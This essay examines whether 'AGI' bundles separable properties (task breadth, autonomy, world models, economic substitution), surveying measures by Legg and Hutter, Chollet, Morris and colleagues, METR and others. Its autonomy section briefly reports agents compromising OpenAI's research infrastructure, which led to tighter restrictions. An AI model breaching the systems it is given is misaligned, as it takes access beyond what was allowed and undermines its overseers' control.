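| Automatic telephone exchange | No | Yes, for one task | No | Yes, of operators |

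There are twelve ways to have one of the four properties without another, and the table gives examples of nine. Examples of two more are easy to find. Software that lets one bookkeeper do the work of two can replace a worker without having any autonomy. A flight simulator also lacks autonomy, since a pilot has to move the controls, but it contains a detailed model of how an aircraft responds to them. The last case, breadth without a world model, is disputed. Some critics think chatbots are an example, while others doubt that anything could be so broad without an internal picture of how the world works.

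A sceptic could reply that all these systems are narrow or weak, so they show only that the properties can occur separately at low levels of capability. A system with a person's breadth would also have to handle long tasks, such as running a project for a year, and any system that could do so would be able to work alone. This is a good objection, because breadth and autonomy overlap by definition once the range of tasks includes long ones, though permission to work alone would still be a separate matter. A full answer would have to describe an extremely capable AI in which the properties remain separate.

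### General intelligence as a set of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, tries to do this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thinks people imagine advanced AI as a mind because human minds are the only high-level intelligence they know. He prefers to look at the services AI provides, such as translating a text, steering a car or recognising a face. In his view, a large enough set of services could do everything people expect of a general agent, without including one. He calls this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name as the report, he says that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI", and that he avoided the older term because people who use it mean an agent.

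The obvious objection is that any fixed set of services, however large, will eventually get a request that none of them covers, and dealing with new problems is much of what people mean by general intelligence. Drexler answers that developing new services is itself a service, made up of smaller ones. Suppose a client wants a tool for designing aircraft wings. One service interprets the request and asks the client to clarify it, another suggests ways to build the tool, and others build, test, monitor and upgrade it. None of these services has to modify itself, and the finished tool doesn't need to be able to build AI.

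Translation is his example of a task that requires deep knowledge but no independent action. A translator benefits from knowing chemistry, history and psychology, so a superb translation system might well have a rich model of the world. But its job ends once it has turned one text into another, so it doesn't need long-term plans.

Drexler also predicts that there would be little reason to build general agents, because they would offer so little beyond what services provide. The bundling argument doesn't depend on this prediction, which has held up poorly. Large language models have combined many services in a single model, and companies have been keen to sell agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that Salesforce aimed to deploy a billion agents by the end of 2025.

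The bundling argument requires only the weaker claim that a set of services could have human-level breadth without being an autonomous agent. The difficulty is coordination, because the set isn't working alone if people decide which services to use and in what order, but it starts to look like an agent if another service makes those decisions for months at a time. Drexler accepts that avoiding such agent-like behaviour needs further study. His proposal makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that breadth and autonomy can remain separate at high levels of capability.

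### Four different kinds of thing

The properties also differ in what sort of thing they are, so they need different tests.

Task breadth is a range of performance. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) defines the generality of a system $M$ as its expected score across an environment of tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is the system's score on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ specifies how likely each task is to come up. The formula doesn't assume that the scores reflect an inner quantity called intelligence. But very different systems can have the same average. A system that gets full marks on half of the tasks (weighted by how often they come up) and zero on the rest scores 0.5, and so does a system that gets half marks on everything. Morris and colleagues instead define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a set standard. If the standard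 is 0.8, the first system covers half the tasks and the second covers none.

A system's autonomy depends partly on what people allow it to do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, treats "delegated authority", meaning which changes a system may make and whose approval it needs, as a separate dimension. A company can change this authority without changing the model. Morris and colleagues likewise hold that better capabilities make more autonomous uses possible but don't determine which uses people choose. They point out that even if fully self-driving cars were everywhere, a driving instructor would still have a use for an ordinary car.

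A world model is a mechanism inside the system. Two systems may give the same answers on a test even though only one has a world model, so correct answers alone are weak evidence of one. Morris and colleagues, who judge a system only by what it can do, would leave world models out of the definition of AGI.

Economic substitution happens in a society and can lag far behind the technology, as it did in telephone exchanges. Mechanical switching existed in the 1880s, but Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, report that AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Operators once made up more than half of the company's workforce, and their work was tied to nearly everything else it did. Even a flawless test of a switch in 1890 would have been of little use for predicting when operators would lose their jobs. Morris and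 colleagues avoid this problem by counting only a system's *potential* to replace workers, which testers could in principle measure.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, draws a bolder conclusion from such differences. Bakshi lists 23 requirements for general intelligence and sorts them into levels of description that belong to different disciplines: computing, anthropology, law and economics. Following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, Bakshi argues that no level reduces to another, because many different arrangements at a lower level can produce the same thing at a higher one, just as coins, banknotes and computer records can all be money. An advance at one level is therefore not automatically progress at the others, which supports the bundling argument's claim that a further link is needed.

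But Bakshi also infers that no single technical advance can produce AGI. This doesn't follow, because properties of different kinds could still have a common cause, even if they need separate evidence. For example, one engineering advance eliminated most telephone operators' jobs, although economics doesn't reduce to engineering.

### Other ways to divide AGI

Morris and colleagues arrange AI systems in a grid. The rows are levels of performance, from "no AI" through "emerging", "competent", "expert" and "exceptional" to "superhuman", and the two columns separate narrow systems from general ones. In 2023 they found narrow systems at every level. They rated Siri competent, the spelling and grammar checker Grammarly expert, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, superhuman. No general AI system had got past "emerging". They put autonomy on a separate scale.

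The grid challenges the bundling argument, because Morris and colleagues use it to place existing definitions of AGI along a single path. They place a definition that already counted the chatbots of 2023 at "emerging", several well-known ones, including Legg's, at "competent", and OpenAI's at "exceptional". If this is right, people disagree mainly about how far along the path AGI begins, and a single word with a level attached would be enough.

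However, the translation loses some of the content. OpenAI's charter requires a system to be highly autonomous, but a position on the grid doesn't show autonomy. The grid also has only two columns for generality, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel insist that generality comes in degrees and give it six levels. MuZero's Go player and Waymo's car would both count as narrow on the grid, although driving involves a much wider set of tasks.

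Aguirre, a physicist, reads the letters A, G and I as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and defines intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. As of early 2025, he thought only humans combined high levels of all three. An AI system that did so could replace people wholesale, and he wants governments to prevent companies from building one. He would allow powerful "Tool AI" that doesn't combine all three at high levels. In his scheme, intelligence requires, among other things, a world model, and combining the three properties leads to the replacement of workers.

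Aguirre therefore separates the properties but keeps the word, reserving it for systems that have them all. He could accept everything in the bundling argument except its recommendation. This seems a reasonable way to keep "AGI", as long as people say they mean this and give evidence for each property. But it makes the term very demanding, because his "full" AGI has to match or beat top human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, which no individual person can do.

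To develop a scheme that would help with regulation, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel examined seven definitions of an AI agent and settled on four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how much a system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. A program that recommends trades has less of it than one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars. They give AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, 1 out of 5 for efficacy because it can affect only a game, and they give Waymo's car 4. Goal complexity covers how well a system can break a goal into parts and balance them, as when a car has to balance speed and safety.

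| Scheme | Main use | Dimensions | World models | Economic substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundling argument | Checking claims about AGI | Task breadth, autonomy, world models, economic substitution | A separate property | A separate property |
| Morris and colleagues | Measuring progress | Performance and generality, with autonomy on another scale | Left out | Only the potential for it |
| Aguirre | Identifying dangerous systems | Autonomy, generality, intelligence | Part of intelligence | A consequence of combining all three |
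| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Regulating agents | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Left out | A possible effect of generality and goal complexity |
| Lassiter and Bent | Evaluating agents | Environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence | Optional | Left out |

Autonomy appears in every row, but only the bundling argument lists world models and economic substitution separately. The other schemes classify systems, and it makes sense for them to leave these two out because a world model is hard to observe and substitution isn't a property of a system. The bundling argument is about what people mean by "AGI", so it has to cover whatever they argue about when they use the word.

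### Is the list arbitrary?

One could object that the list of four is arbitrary, since it omits reliability, physical skill and learning from experience. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Morris and colleagues quote, requires AGI to be about as reliable as human intelligence, and one of his proposed tests is whether it can work as a competent cook in any kitchen.

Reliability is the easiest of these to accommodate. It is how consistently a system does a task well, so it is part of performance. Any claim about breadth or autonomy should include it. Reliability matters most for autonomy, because errors accumulate over many steps. Aguirre calculates that a system needs about 97% reliability at each step to complete a 20-step task correctly half the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 12% of the time. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time can still be useful if someone checks each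 answer.

Physical skill comes under breadth because it adds to the tasks a system can do. Morris and colleagues take this view and don't make physical skill a requirement for AGI. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how most of the field dropped physical tasks, such as making coffee or fixing a car, from its definitions when robotics fell behind computing. The narrower definition becomes a problem only when someone uses it to make a claim about all human work, since a system could do everything people do at a computer and still be unable to replace a plumber.

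Leaving out learning from experience is harder to justify. Goertzel and Pennachin thought intelligence was impossible without it, Chollet built his definition around it, and *A Definition of AGI*, the 2025 proposal by 33 researchers, counts poor long-term memory against current models. Judging by how people use the word "AGI", there is a stronger case for including learning on the list than world models.

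Learning partly fits under breadth, if the range of tasks includes those a system could learn. But Drexler points out that learning and competence, which go together in people, are separable in machines. For example, driverless cars can send their driving data to a central developer, who trains better software and installs it in every car, although no car learns anything on the road. Two systems might also do the same tasks equally well when only one of them can learn new ones, and none of the four properties clearly captures that difference. Learning could defensibly be added as a fifth property, and the argument would still hold because it only requires several separable properties.

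A more awkward problem is that the same reasoning could split each of the four properties. Task breadth covers both mathematics and cookery, and a system can be good at one and bad at the other. If we had to abandon every general term whose parts can be separated, we would have to abandon "task breadth" too, and would eventually have only a list of individual tasks. How finely to divide depends on the decision being made. An employer who wants to leave an agent alone with the accounts needs to know how reliably it does bookkeeping without supervision, but not whether it can write poetry. A finance ministry that wants to forecast income-tax revenue needs to know how many paid workers AI will replace.

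## Task breadth

Task breadth can mean how many tasks a system can already do or how many it could learn to do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) uses this distinction to sort definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by the work a system can do, while Chollet defines it by a system's ability to acquire skills.

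As Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must be good at learning and could probably learn many other things. A chess program may have got its skill from its programmers instead.

Programs that learn from data can have the same limitation. Chollet describes a simple one that keeps a table of situations in a video game, each with a good response. In a new situation, it finds the most similar one in the table and copies the response. With unlimited data it could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling anything unlike the situations in its table. A real example is OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained on 45,000 years' worth of Dota 2. It beat top players at a restricted version with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't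 champions found reliable ways to win.

Testing a system on more tasks doesn't show that it can learn something new if its developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare it for each one. A high score then shows only that the system can do many tasks.

Language models can learn from the text they are given during a session, but they have mostly not kept what they learned. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, described models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world", according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, thinks he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports that Vinyals still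 thinks they lack the ability to learn from experience.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent takes actions, and the environment returns observations and rewards, which are numbers that indicate how well the agent is doing. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best guess is one head if the coins are fair, but it may be zero or two if they are biased, and an intelligent player would eventually notice the bias.

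Their measure adds up an agent's results over every environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. In the coin game, it covers the coins' odds and the payments.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
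- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the total, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

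The weights are necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. On an intelligence test, the expected answer for the number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but we think it's sensible to bet on 10. An agent that bets on simple explanations in this way will do well on this measure.

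Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, because chess is only one environment, with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess but would score higher overall, since it could exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

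Goldfeder and colleagues classify the formula as a measure of ability, not adaptability. This is a little unfair, because the agent has to work out which environment it is in, and the sooner it does, the more reward it can collect. Learning therefore counts, but only through its effect on the total reward.

Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that describes each environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest, you would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them. A real test could also cover only a finite sample of the infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter accepted these limits because they wanted to get the concept right first and approximate it later. Legg and Veness worked on the approximation in *An Approximation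 of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

A deeper problem is that the weights may be wrong. They depend on the length of the shortest program for each environment, which in turn depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter note that switching languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, which they expect to be small. But a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 1,000, so two reasonable languages might rank the same agents differently. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. It also seems odd that an office or a hospital would count for almost nothing because it is complex.

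### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The measure must account for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the new situations differ from those it practised on. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks that nobody prepared them for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

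His formal version separates the learner from what it produces. During training, the learner sees examples, gets feedback and produces a "skill program", which then has to handle new situations. For a game, the learner is the training algorithm, and the skill program is the finished network that plays. By this standard, any intelligence belongs to the algorithm rather than the network.

Chollet wants tests to rely only on knowledge that humans seem to have from birth, so that comparisons with people are fair. This knowledge includes basic geometry, a sense of small numbers, and the ideas that objects don't suddenly vanish and that some things act to achieve goals. The tests should involve no words, cultural symbols or familiar games. He designed the ARC puzzles to follow these principles.

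It is unclear how the definition applies to a language model trained on much of the internet, and an ARC score doesn't resolve this. If the training counts as experience, the model has had vastly more than any person, and its efficiency is presumably terrible. Hassabis has similarly said that the brain "doesn't need to ingest the whole of the internet to understand things", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*. If the training counts as prior knowledge, Chollet's rules exclude the model from the test because it has more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. One could also ignore the training and measure only how fast the model learns within a session, which makes it look much better.

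Aguilera Briones worries that the ARC tests measure an aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that learning efficiently is all we mean by intelligence, though he grants that it is a sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim more than this. He says many definitions may be valid and he wants one that is useful for research. He also accepts that skill is the right thing to measure if all you want is a particular task done. An employer who needs invoices checked doesn't care how many examples the system needed, unless the invoices change and it has to learn again.

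### Are humans general?

Many definitions of AGI use people as the example of general intelligence. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, thinks this is a mistake. On a podcast in 2025 he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS", arguing that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which he thinks people play terribly because they don't have enough memory to search the possible moves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* recounts the argument that followed his remarks.

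Goldfeder and colleagues argue that when we call Magnus Carlsen good at chess, we mean good for a human. Writing a program that beats him is now fairly easy. They think evolution made us good at what mattered for survival and that we can't see what we are missing.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He used "generality" to mean that a system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks both brains and large AI models come close to being Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation. He also found people's invention of chess, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, more impressive than how well they play it.

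Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they haven't confused the two ideas, because humans have neither kind of intelligence. Humans can't act intelligently in every computable environment, as universal intelligence requires, and they can't learn every computable task, as the other kind requires. Even if brains are roughly Turing machines, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider far from obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

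They are right that an argument from unlimited resources proves very little. With unlimited memory and the right program, a cheap laptop could also carry out any computation, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. But failing at most possible problems doesn't count for much against a system either, since most of them contain no learnable pattern. Chollet makes a related point about the "no free lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues use against generality. According to the theorem, all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across every possible problem. But this average weights every conceivable problem equally, and the problems we meet in our universe are a very unusual selection.

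Concrete failures are good evidence that human intelligence has limits. Chollet says that people are bad at multiplying 10-digit numbers and can't really handle four-dimensional puzzles. They are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. But he notes that people also play the piano and solve linear algebra problems, which evolution can hardly have prepared them for. He compares the mind to the body, which evolved for running on the savannah and can climb Everest but wouldn't survive on Venus. This comparison is more convincing than the claim that people adapt well only to the kinds of task they evolved to do.

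Chollet concludes that humans are general "in a limited sense", which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms. Much of this dispute is about which tasks to count, because humans are very general across the tasks they care about but not at all general across everything computable. The chess example also depends on the level of skill required, since almost anyone can learn to play chess badly.

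Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). Such a system could learn to beat people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect specialised systems to do best, because a system with limited capacity has to divide it among its tasks, and learning one task can interfere with learning another. Their main example is the protein-folding program AlphaFold, which they don't think should also handle unrelated tasks such as folding laundry.

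SAI is a less specialised goal than it sounds, because it still covers every task that people can do. Somebody still has to choose the tasks on which to time the system, and the definition limits those beyond human ability to ones with "utility", a term it leaves open. GPT-6 Astra counts against the claim that specialists always win, because it scored highly in advanced mathematics and can also operate computers and explore unfamiliar games. Goldfeder and colleagues might reply that a general model can be specialised on the inside, since they already say this of models that send each query to a different part of the network. But if that counts as specialisation, it is hard to see what result could prove them wrong.

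### Is breadth enough?

In their 2023 Noema essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the best AI models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They expected people to look back on those models, despite their many flaws, as the first true examples of AGI. The essay lists five ways the models were general, including the topics they could discuss, the tasks they could do and the kinds of data they could handle, such as text and images. It also points out that the models could do tasks nobody had explicitly trained them on, which older AI programs generally couldn't.

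In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) called this an "epic act of goal-post shifting". Morris and colleagues were milder, citing the essay as one view among several, but their own framework requires performance as well as breadth, and they place the chatbots of that time on the lowest level of general AI. Todd calls the missing combination "general and weak" and suggests GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as a possible example.

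A measure of task breadth needs a minimum level of performance, because otherwise a program that answers "I don't know" to every question would have perfect breadth. The disagreement is over how high the minimum should be.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, set the required breadth at the level of an individual person. They argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current language models are already AGI, as Johnson reports for the university. They require both a range of domains and strong performance within each. In their view, AGI doesn't have to be perfect, work like a brain or know everything, which no person does. It doesn't need a body either, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

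They judge a system by increasingly demanding evidence, much as we judge a person. The lowest tier is holding an ordinary conversation, and the next is winning olympiad medals or solving PhD-level problems in several fields. Johnson says that the best models have reached both. They don't require the third tier, revolutionary scientific discoveries, because hardly any human reaches it. They also don't count autonomy or profitability as part of intelligence. This is a clear way to use the term, but accepting their claim gives no reason to conclude that AI can run a project alone or replace its staff.

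Todd, writing in early 2026, also used people as the standard but reached the opposite conclusion. He pointed out that AI was then worse than almost all humans at organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or at running a vending machine while someone tried to scam it. Todd counts AI's weakness at organising a contractor as a gap in breadth, but Chen and his colleagues would treat it as a lack of autonomy because the task is long.

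The argument that no person can do everything works for gaps that vary from one person to another, such as not knowing calculus or not being able to cook, but less well for things that nearly everyone can do. Inconsistency is a related weakness. Hassabis said in February 2026 that models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still got elementary maths wrong if the question was phrased a certain way, the Hindustan Times reported.

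Hassabis has also proposed a much harder test, training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Nearly every human who has ever lived would fail it, so it's a poor test of whether a system's abilities are as broad as a person's, though it may be a good test of scientific creativity.

### Ten abilities and a total

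To score breadth, one has to choose a set of tasks and decide how much each one counts. *A Definition of AGI* takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on test results. It has ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and a well-educated adult would get 100. The scores for two OpenAI models were:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
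|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in two years, but all the improvement came from seven of the ten abilities. GPT-5 still scored zero on long-term memory storage, which covers learning and retaining new information. It also scored zero on a one-point item that requires working out an unstated rule from feedback. These are among the parts of the test that deal most directly with learning, so its 57% reflects what the model could do much more than what it could learn.

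The project's website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so it had no score for Astra. Todd expected GPT-5.4 in a good harness to score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but below 100%. He also doubted that 100% would be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to turn into a test.

The researchers chose equal weights to give priority to breadth. The theory doesn't imply that hearing is as important as mathematics, and different weights would give a different total. The researchers also say that the score measures a mind's abilities and doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

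### Three averages of the same scores

Adding up points has another effect. Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 10% on the tenth. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is

$$\frac{9\times 90+10}{10}=82\%.$$

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

$$\left(90^{9}\times 10\right)^{1/10}\approx 72\%.$$

The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

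$$\frac{10}{\frac{9}{90}+\frac{1}{10}}=50\%.$$

The same system could therefore be most of the way to AGI or only halfway there, depending on the average used. The choice of average also affects which improvements count most as progress. If developers doubled the weak score to 20%, the arithmetic mean would rise by only 1 point, but the harmonic mean by nearly 17. Raising the nine strong scores to 100% instead would increase the arithmetic mean by 9 points and the harmonic mean by less than 3.

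The best type of average to use depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. For example, a translator can be excellent without an ear for music, but a project manager who forgets everything overnight will probably fail, however well they write.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks that general intelligence is more like the second case and that the arithmetic mean makes current models look too good. Fourati's measure calculates a range of averages, from the arithmetic mean through the geometric to the harmonic, and then averages the results. Applied to the ten abilities, it lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% is Fourati's figure for the arithmetic mean, slightly higher than the original 57%.

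GPT-5's score falls mainly because it got zero for memory storage. A single zero makes both the geometric and the harmonic mean zero, however good the other scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. The result is quite sensitive to this choice. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage, the same formula would give it about 36% instead of 24%, even though no test of this kind could reliably distinguish 1% from zero.

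Fourati argues that the stricter scores are more realistic because they are closer to results on hard reasoning tests, such as GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-4's score of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support. There are only a couple of comparisons, and there is no reason for a percentage on a puzzle test to equal a percentage of human ability. The more general criticism of the arithmetic mean still holds, because the mean can hide the complete absence of an ability that many tasks require. Fourati recommends publishing both kinds of average and accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

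### A profile instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues don't give a total score, so they don't have to choose how to average. Their list, like the one in *A Definition of AGI*, has ten items, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Both lists start from research on human cognition but divide it quite differently. Burnell and colleagues list attention and learning separately and leave out mathematics and speed, which each count for a tenth of the total in *A Definition of AGI*.

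They propose a three-stage protocol:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using questions that its developers haven't seen and that an independent party has checked.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, under the same conditions and with the same tools.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system beats, and present the ten results side by side as a cognitive profile.

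Access to tools can change what a task measures. Burnell and colleagues note that a history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet. They want people who take the test to have the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

A hypothetical system whose profile is above the human median on all ten faculties would be more consistently capable than a typical adult, because most people are below the median on something. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all ten. In reality abilities tend to go together, so there would be more such people, but probably still a minority.

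When the framework came out in March 2026, it had no results for real systems, and many of the tests it needs didn't exist. Burnell and colleagues announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests covering the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. It is also unclear what a low score on one faculty would mean in practice. For instance, they expect that a system that can't plan would struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate such links.

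## Autonomy over long tasks

One of Todd's examples of what AI did badly was organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. A chatbot can manage most of the steps one at a time, such as writing an email or comparing two quotes. The hard part is doing dozens of them over several weeks without being told what comes next. Researchers usually treat this as a matter of autonomy, meaning the ability to finish a task unaided, but people also use the word for permission to act without approval and for choosing one's own goals.

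### One model, with and without approval

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in its payment software and release the repaired version. On Monday, an employee has to approve every command that changes a file. On Tuesday, the company removes the approval step and gives the same model the same job in the same harness. The agent has more permission on Tuesday but no more ability. On both days it chooses subgoals, such as reading the error log before changing the code, but the company chose the goal. Few employers would want an agent that chose its own goals, because it might decide that the company should stop taking card payments.

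The approval step can still distort a measurement of the agent's ability. If the employee blocks a command that would have deleted the customer records, Monday's run may succeed where Tuesday's fails, and the employee deserves some of the credit. To measure what the agent can do alone, a tester has to remove the approval step and run the test on a copy of the system, where mistakes do no harm.

This is a problem for data from ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use agents, found that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. Some of those interventions were presumably unnecessary, but counting all these tasks as the agents' own work would still exaggerate their ability.

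A developer can also give a model less freedom because it seems more capable. According to the same report, OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service that it used for training and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. In August, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to confine the model to higher-security research environments. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59% the following week. The July incident also shows that rules about what agents may do are of little use without enforcement.

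### Six levels of autonomy

Morris and colleagues describe autonomy as a scale of ways in which people and AI can divide the work.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Checking grammar |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarising a set of documents |
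| 3. Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals | Training at chess with a program that plays and analyses |
| 4. Expert | AI leads, while a person gives feedback or does smaller parts | Using AI to drive a scientific discovery |
| 5. Agent | AI works without a person | A personal assistant that runs itself |

An autonomy level describes how people use a system, so the same model can be a consultant in one office and an agent in another. Morris and colleagues expected the agent level to become possible with "exceptional" general AI, the second-highest grade on their performance scale.

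They don't treat the top of the scale as the goal, because each level brings its own risks. People may trust a consultant too much, for example, while a fully autonomous agent might pursue the wrong objective or concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it. A hospital could therefore reasonably keep a system at level 2 even if it is capable of level 5. But nothing stops a company from switching off the approval step before the system is ready.

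The scale combines two of the meanings of autonomy, since moving from level 2 to level 4 changes both how much of the work the AI does and who is in charge. It is therefore useful for deciding how to use a system, but too broad to measure the system's ability.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI models' ability to finish tasks unaided and expresses it as a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* outlines the method, and Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives examples of the tasks.

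1. METR collects tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as a question about the syntax of a programming language. A longer one is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips, which takes about eight hours. The hardest in the early 2026 version took about 30 hours.
2. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It uses a geometric mean, so one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. For some tasks METR only estimates the time.
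3. The model attempts the same tasks with nobody helping, and METR records how often it succeeds.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also publishes the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

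where $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the formula gives one half. Using the logarithm means that going from one minute to two counts for as much as going from one hour to two.

A time horizon of four hours describes the length of a task, measured by how long it takes people. The model itself might finish in ten minutes or run all night.

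The method's great advantage is that it puts very weak and very strong models on one scale. Lee gives horizons of about two seconds for GPT-2, 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, released in December 2024) and three hours for GPT-5. The best models' horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026).

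### Do errors simply add up?

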